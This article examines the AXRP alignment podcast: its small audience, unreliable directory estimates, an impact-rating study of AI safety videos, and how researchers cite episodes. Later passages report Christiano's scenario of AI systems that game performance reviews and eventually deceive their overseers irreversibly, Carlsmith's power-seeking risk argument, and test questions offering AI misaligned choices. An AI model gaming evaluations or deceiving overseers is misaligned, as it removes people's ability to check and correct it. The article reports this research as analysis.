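Even Filan, who was working at METR when they recorded the episode, misunderstood one of Lifland's definitions. Lifland defined a "superhuman coder" as AI that a company would value as highly as 30 copies of each of its human programmers, all working 30 times faster. Filan thought the extra copies and speed applied to the AI, which made the milestone sound easier than it was, and they needed several exchanges to sort it out. A newcomer who made the same mistake couldn't ask for clarification and might not notice.

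## Who listens to AXRP, and how many?

AXRP's audience is small, and the only download figure Filan is known to have disclosed is more than five years old. When he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for help with production costs, he reported 200 to 400 downloads per episode as of early March 2021, when the show was about three months old. Asya Bergal, who wrote up the grant for the fund, consulted a guide that would put AXRP in the top 10% to 25% of podcasts. That ranking mostly reflects how few listeners the typical podcast has. Bergal called the metric "pretty dubious" and thought it was too early to tell how well the show would do.

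A download means only that a device fetched the audio file. Podcast apps automatically fetch new episodes for people who may never play them, and bots fetch them too, so downloads can exceed listeners. But download counts also leave out anyone who watches AXRP on YouTube or reads the transcripts.

Filan doesn't appear to have published a later download figure or a total for his YouTube views. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported a further grant for 12 episodes but gave no audience figure. AXRP's undated support page describes the listener base as "small enough that your voice can really be informative", which could mean 500 people or 5,000.

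### Who the listeners are

In June 2023 Filan asked his audience to fill in a short survey with three required multiple-choice questions. He said on AXRP's website that he wanted to know where listeners were in their careers and how the podcast could serve them better. He doesn't seem to have published the results, so people outside the show don't know what share of the audience are students, working researchers or interested outsiders.

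An earlier survey gives a rough idea of the show's reach among people interested in or working on AI alignment. *Quick survey on AI alignment resources* (2022), an invitation posted on LessWrong that June, asked them to rate the material they had used. Filan ran the survey but kept his name off it so that it wouldn't influence what people said about AXRP. Ninety-nine people rated at least one resource.

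Filan released each resource's average rating and that average multiplied by the number of people who rated it. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the number of raters. For AXRP, that is 59 divided by 2.6, or about 23 people who had spent more than half an hour with the show. The same calculation gives about 64 for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Roughly eight of AXRP's 23 raters were paid to do technical alignment research, and about 14 were trying to move into it, though some may have been in both groups.

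These numbers are four years old and come from a very small group of volunteers, but they suggest that even among people interested in alignment, most hadn't spent much time with AXRP, and that a fair share of those who had were professionals.

### Estimates from podcast directories

Several websites give much higher numbers for AXRP. CastFox, a podcast directory, estimates 1,001 to 10,000 listeners for each new episode and 5,001 to 25,000 a month. If correct, these estimates would mean the show has grown a good deal since 2021, but the top of the first range is ten times the bottom, and CastFox's estimates for other shows are hard to believe.

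CastFox labels a series introducing effective altruism, which 80,000 Hours released in 2021, "long inactive". It still estimates that the series has 73,000 to 266,000 listeners a month, including 51,000 to 186,000 for each new episode, although there are no new episodes. CastFox bases the estimate on the series' chart positions in 11 countries. For example, it converts 136th place among courses in Britain into 5,000 to 30,000 listeners. For Patel's show, CastFox estimates 909,000 to 3 million followers but reports having tracked 5,700 "real followers".

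Another site, Choppity, gives the 80,000 Hours Podcast 150,000 subscribers on YouTube, an estimated 350,000 followers on Spotify and about 450,000 on Apple Podcasts. These add up to about 950,000, but the charity's own total for all three platforms was about 127,000 in late 2025. The show may have grown since then, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

Podcast directories have a commercial reason to estimate every show's audience, even when they know little about it. Rephonic, which describes streaming numbers as "notoriously tricky to find", sells estimates for AXRP and three million other podcasts.

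Actual counts exist for individual podcast apps. In early 2026, Castbox showed 82 subscribers to AXRP and 1,733 plays, an average of about 29 for each of the 60 items then in the feed. These counts are better evidence than a modelled range, but they cover only one app, and nobody has published what share of AXRP's listeners use it.

### The audiences of the larger shows

The larger shows are no easier to compare, because the available figures measure different things. The figure for 80,000 Hours is about 127,000 subscribers, which may count someone twice if they follow the show on two platforms and may include people who haven't listened for years.

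The available figure for the Future of Life Institute Podcast's audience comes from Trazzi, not the institute. In September 2025, Trazzi added up the views on the podcast's YouTube playlist and got about 1 million across all episodes. That total leaves out listens in audio apps.

Patel's YouTube channel had passed a million subscribers by September 2026, according to the tracking site CreatorDB. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sponsor the podcast* page in the spring of 2026, 18.9% of the audience were company founders, 23.6% worked at startups and 18.8% planned to work in AI. Patel has an obvious interest in making his audience attractive to advertisers, but he has still published more about his audience than Filan has about AXRP's.

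These figures cannot be converted into downloads per episode, so they do not show how many times larger than AXRP each show is. But a million subscribers is so much more than a few hundred downloads that Patel's audience is almost certainly far larger than AXRP's, even if AXRP has grown many times over since 2021.

### Weighing an audience instead of counting it

A small audience could still matter a lot if it consisted of the right people. In their September 2025 study of AI safety videos, Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to put numbers on this. They started with viewer-minutes, which are views multiplied by the length of the video and the share of it that the average viewer watches. Where creators didn't send their own data, Abramovitch usually assumed a share of 33%. He then multiplied by three ratings:

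- **Audience:** how valuable it is to reach these viewers, with a random member of the world's population set at 1. Most ratings should fall between 0.1 and 100.
- **Fidelity:** how well a minute of the video conveys something important, compared with an average minute from Robert Miles. If two minutes are worth one of Miles's, the rating is 0.5.
- **Message:** how close the message is to the one the rater most wants to spread, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1.

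Finally, he divided the result by cost, which included a fair wage for unpaid workers. Good channels got roughly 150 to 300 adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. The best results came from two channels that earned money, AI Species and The Cognitive Revolution, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts generally did worse.

The study doesn't seem to have included AXRP. In the comments on its EA Forum version, *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), Michael Dickens re-ranked the ten entries in the spreadsheet, and AXRP wasn't one of them. Abramovitch was still adding entries at the time, so it may have been added later. The method would have suited AXRP badly anyway, because it counted video views and left out audio. The host of The Cognitive Revolution told Abramovitch that his show got more engagement from audio than from video. Abramovitch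 planned to cover podcasts next.

An invented example shows how the formula could favour a show like AXRP. Neither column describes a real programme.

| | Specialist interview | General video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Length in minutes | 120 | 20 |
| Share watched | 25% | 40% |
| Viewer-minutes | 30,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $3,000 | $20,000 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 10 | 40 |
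| Audience rating | 30 | 3 |
| Fidelity rating | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Message rating | 1 | 1 |
| Adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar | 150 | 60 |

The interview has a hundredth of the views but scores two and a half times as high per dollar. That result depends on the audience rating of 30. At 12, the rating Abramovitch gave Miles's audience, the two scores would be equal. At 6, the rating he gave The Cognitive Revolution, the interview would score 30, half as much as the other. Someone who wanted AXRP to come out well or badly could get either result by choosing the rating, without changing any facts about the show.

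Abramovitch's evidence for the audience ratings was the informal survey in which nobody had named Patel. He had asked about 50 people, and everyone named Miles first. He met about 46 of them at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a social event called Taco Tuesday, and he accepted that this skewed the answers towards San Francisco and AI safety. He also suggested income as a crude check, by which the average American would rate about 7. But he cared more about reaching a poor computer science student at MIT than reaching a mid-level property developer in Miami.

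The formula has one audience rating for both persuading listeners that AI is dangerous and helping them understand research, so it's unclear how he would rate a listener who already works on alignment. There is little point in persuading such a person, but helping them better understand someone else's research might be very valuable.

### Trazzi's objections and the reply

Trazzi, whose videos scored badly, found errors in the data. The study listed 17 million views for the Future of Life Institute Podcast, but that was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel. About 12 million of those views came from three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast's playlist had about 1 million.

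The correction would move the podcast from fourth to ninth of the ten in Dickens's ranking by views per dollar. Dickens had given it 35 views per dollar, but 1 million views on the same $500,000 budget would be two. Viewer-minutes would fall less if the podcast episodes were longer than the other videos on the channel.

Trazzi also thought that 33%, an assumption based on conversations with creators, was too high for podcasts. Viewers of his most popular ones watched 12% on average, compared with about 40% for a good 12-minute video of his. At 12%, the average viewer would watch just over 14 minutes of a two-hour interview, rather than 40. His figure is a measurement, but it comes from one channel and may not hold for AXRP, whose listeners perhaps choose an episode because they want the detail.

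His third complaint was that some of the podcasts had bought views through advertising. He cited an episode with 20,000 views and only 50 likes, a ratio of 0.25%, which he said was 20 to 40 times too low for an unpromoted video. He argued that if nearly all of a show's views come from adverts, its viewer-minutes per dollar mainly measure the price of advertising on YouTube.

Abramovitch conceded that he had used the whole channel's numbers for the Future of Life Institute. He said the institute hadn't answered him yet, and that its figures had a wide margin of error. He had begun working out better estimates of how much people watch at different lengths, but stopped when creators started sending him real data. He disagreed with the point about advertising, arguing that a show's costs already include its adverts and that promotion may bring in people who would otherwise never have seen the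 video. Chen agreed that paid adverts reach less engaged viewers by default, and thought the question was how much to discount them.

That reply addresses the cost of a view but not its value. If an advert brings in people who leave after a minute, assuming that every viewer watches 33% of a video counts each of them as watching 40 minutes of a two-hour interview. Actual watch-time data would fix this, so there is good reason to trust the study more for the creators who supplied it.

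Dickens's more basic criticism was that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes fell only slightly, since nobody changes career because of a one-minute clip. If Dickens is right, counting minutes greatly overstates the value of a two-hour AXRP interview, at least as an introduction to AI risk. But the second hour may be the more useful one for a listener who wants to understand a particular paper.

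In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi proposed counting what viewers do instead. A video by the small channel Siliconversations urged people to email their political representatives about AI, and led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but, from what Trazzi had heard, far fewer emails. AXRP would do poorly by that measure, because Filan's interviews rarely ask listeners to take immediate action. Trazzi's solution was to compare shows only with others of the same kind, which for AXRP would mean other technical podcasts.

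## How do researchers and students use AXRP?

In the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its 2021 grant to AXRP, Asya Bergal supported the funding partly by arguing that informal conversation can show researchers' motives, and how confident they are in their conclusions, better than published work does. Bergal had listened to or read several episodes, and had sometimes understood research better from a talk than from the paper, as with Jared Kaplan's work on how AI systems improve with scale. At least one AXRP listener had apparently found the same. That is very little testimony, but the transcripts contain good examples of what Bergal meant.

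Early in his 2021 interview, Paul Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Filan asked whether that was the loss if alignment failed, or an average that allowed for the chance of success. Christiano said it was the average. He thought the loss would be close to 100% if people messed up alignment as badly as possible.

The two readings differ by a factor of five to ten. An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a 15% chance of losing everything and a 30% chance of losing half are both expected losses of 15%. Christiano's figure therefore isn't quite a probability of disaster, but without Filan's follow-up, someone could easily have quoted it as one, or as the fairly modest loss that failure would cause.

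Christiano was also more confident in some of his claims than in others. He was very unsure when AI would greatly speed up most of what people do, giving it a 5% to 10% chance within ten years, perhaps 25% within 20 and 50% within 40. He was more confident that the next stage would be short, with AI going from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete in one to five years. When Filan asked about the economics of growth, Christiano called himself "more hobbyist than expert".

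Caspar Oesterheld was similarly frank about the title of his paper "Robust program equilibrium". The simplest way for two programs that can read each other's code to cooperate is for each to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, but then one extra space in either program stops them cooperating. Oesterheld wanted programs that didn't depend on such details. In *49* (Filan, 2026), he explained that "robust" was an intuitive idea with no formal definition, and that a game theorist who came to his poster on the follow-up paper had found this strange. A student might well have assumed from the title that the paper defined the term.

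Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) made an argument like Bergal's in *Why They Disagree*, a study of disagreement about AI risk that used another long interview show, the Lex Fridman Podcast. They thought two or three hours of conversation would show what people mean by their words, their beliefs about cause and effect, and their values more readily than written statements or shorter media. This was only their reason for choosing the data, and comparing interviews with the same people's papers would give stronger evidence.

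### A citation in Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith (2021) drew on a podcast interview for one small part of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a six-premise argument that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. That part concerns training methods that search through possible AI systems and keep the ones that score well. Even if the scores measure exactly what the designers want, the selected system may have learned a different goal that happened to correlate with high scores during training.

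One reason to expect this is that the other goal may be simpler and so easier to learn. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it is much easier to evolve a creature that cares about sex and avoiding injury than one that understands what genes are and wants to spread them. In a footnote, Carlsmith credits this point to Evan Hubinger, who made it "on a podcast (either this one, or this one)". The reference list has two interviews with Hubinger, AXRP's fourth episode and one from the Future of Life Institute Podcast, so he almost certainly meant those.

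Carlsmith cited the AXRP episode to acknowledge where he had heard an argument, and the citation is not evidence that the argument is right. He named Hubinger's 2019 paper, the subject of the episode, as the main inspiration for that part of the report. He used the interview to supplement the paper, which is roughly how Bergal had expected people to use the show.

The same reference list contains five podcast interviews: two from 80,000 Hours, two from the Future of Life Institute and one from AXRP. AXRP was only about four months old when the report first came out, so these counts aren't a fair test of the shows' influence. The AXRP reference also shows why citations of the show are hard to count. The footnote doesn't name either podcast, and the reference is to the LessWrong copy of the episode instead of the one on axrp.net, so a search for links to axrp.net would miss it.

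### Transcripts as data

Researchers can also use transcripts without quoting anyone. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 to write test questions based on the risks discussed in documents about AI safety. Each question puts an AI system in a high-stakes situation and offers it two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action is usually made to look useful.

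One set of 2,671 questions came from 136 documents, which included 14 transcripts from the 80,000 Hours Podcast and ten from Patel's show, but none from AXRP. The project needed scenarios in which an AI system might be tempted to misbehave. A general conversation about AI risk probably contains more of those than an interview about singular learning theory, although Filan's episode on AI-enabled coups might have been suitable.

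Much of the preparation is already done for anyone who wanted to study AXRP this way, because it has its own transcripts, made with paid help. Koçak and colleagues collected 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast and, where there was no official transcript, used an AI transcription service with a reported accuracy of 98%. At that rate, a 20,000-word interview would contain about 400 mistakes.

Guess That AXRP, a game that Filan recommends on the show's website, also uses the text. Players see a random sentence and guess which episode it came from.

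### Students and forum readers

Students can use an episode's notes as a reading list. The notes for Oesterheld's interview, copied on radio.at, link to eight items, including the two papers he came to discuss, work on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, and two tournaments in which people entered their own programs.

Filan had taken part in one of the tournaments, where entrants could submit up to three programs and bet on which would win. He told Oesterheld he realised too late that he should have written two programs that cooperated with his third and defected against everyone else's, then bet on the third. A student could learn from that story about designing such a tournament as well as playing in one.

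Episodes can be difficult to follow even with notes and transcripts. One listener with a humanities degree commented that they had followed an episode well for about 20 minutes, but had to stop at 28:19 to find out what a convex probability set was. They had never needed to do this with AXRP before. Someone replied with an explanation the interview hadn't given, that a set of probability distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it.

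Most episodes get no such discussion on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research where Filan cross-posts them. In August 2026, its AXRP page showed 15 episodes, 11 of which had no comments by the site's count. The other four had 14 comments in total. Six were on episode 27, in which Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt discussed AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

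The pattern on LessWrong looks similar. On GreaterWrong, episode 27 had ten comments and 69 points, the score from readers' votes, while episodes 26, 28 and 40 had between 12 and 26 points and no comments. People evidently read or at least approved of episodes they didn't discuss. But with so few comments, a lack of public objections to something a guest said is poor evidence that other researchers agree with it.

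### Citing and correcting an episode

Each transcript has its own page on axrp.net, with the date, episode number, guest and topic in the address. The Oesterheld transcript also gives a time for each speaker's turn, so someone can cite a particular answer instead of the whole two-and-a-half-hour episode. Square brackets mark words an editor has added.

Older episodes can be less convenient to use. The Christiano transcript has section headings but no timestamps, and an interview with Ajeya Cotra (episode 7.5) exists only as text because of an audio problem. Directory dates can also be slightly off. For episodes 47 and 50, radio.at gives dates one day earlier than those in the transcript URLs.

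Oesterheld has withdrawn the answer he gave at 2:00:06 in his interview, so it is better not to cite it. He and Filan were discussing programs that choose a move by simulating the other player. These programs make some random choices, and using the same random numbers lets them coordinate. The answer seems to have been about the case where each program passes its own random numbers to the opponent it is simulating.

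In his note, Oesterheld wrote that his answer was wrong, at least as he now interpreted what Filan had said. Inside each simulation, the two players' choices are correlated because the program running it supplies the random numbers for both. But the real programs have different random numbers, so their final moves are uncorrelated, just as if neither had passed any numbers to its simulations. He added that the simulations stop in the usual way, and that he and Filan discuss something similar later in the episode.

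This is a good correction because it gives the exact time and explains the mistake. But it is in the episode notes, not at the top of the transcript page. A reader who went straight to the transcript could miss it, and so could a researcher who collected the transcripts as data without the notes.

### The limits of an interview as a source

Nobody peer reviews an AXRP interview. Oesterheld found his own mistake, but another guest might never check the recording. For a theorem or an experimental result, a student should cite the paper, where readers can at least examine the proof or method. The interview is a better source for why someone did the research or how much they believed the result at the time.

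The date matters because guests change their minds. In 2021, Christiano thought AI was fairly unlikely to transform most work even within ten years. Mowshowitz reported a far more urgent forecast from Christiano's November 2026 interview with Patel. That forecast was about a different event, but it would still be a mistake to cite the 2021 numbers as his current view.

Written work can go out of date as well, though it is easier to revise. In April 2021, Carlsmith put the risk of existential catastrophe from his scenario at about 5%. In May 2022, he added a dated note to the abstract raising his estimate to above 10%. Filan can add a note to an old episode too, but someone listening to the audio will still hear the old number. An interview about a paper also covers the research only as it stood when the interview was recorded. The notes to Lifland's episode link to a long critique of AI 2027's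 timeline model and to his team's response.

Another limitation is that Filan is an insider who sympathizes with his guests, but he does press objections. In the 2021 interview, he asked Christiano why people wouldn't just fix AI systems as problems came up, since AI would presumably become "moderately naughty" before it became catastrophic.

Christiano compared a misaligned system to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. Suppose the employee fakes a week's results and the employer finds out the week after. The employer can start judging performance over a month, which makes that kind of cheating a bad strategy. The employee now behaves better but still cares only about the review.

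Filan asked why people would do something "so transparently silly" as choosing a fix that predictably left the worst danger in place. Christiano answered that it might not look silly at the time, because longer reviews would have solved every problem anyone had seen, and any remaining danger would be of a new kind. If people relied on AI systems to check each other, and all the systems pursued good reviews, the systems might eventually deceive everyone irreversibly. People might worry about this, but refusing to use the systems would be expensive, and each company could argue that a less careful one would go ahead anyway.

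Filan then reminded Christiano that he had promised a second part to his answer, which was that there might be no good fix. Christiano said it wasn't clear to him that anyone had a long-term strategy for building aligned AI, and that existing plans relied on learning more along the way. This was a significant admission from someone whose job was to find such a strategy, and Filan got it by keeping track of an unfinished answer.

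He didn't pursue it, turning instead to questions that someone even more worried than Christiano might ask, such as whether one AI system could go from having little effect to running the world within a month. He also hadn't yet raised an objection that Carlsmith attributes to sceptics including Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, that people seek power because of how they evolved, and AI systems won't share that history. Carlsmith replied that the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on AI resembling people, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. But he took seriously the stronger form of the objection, that developers who actively try may find it fairly easy to train AI systems not to seek power.
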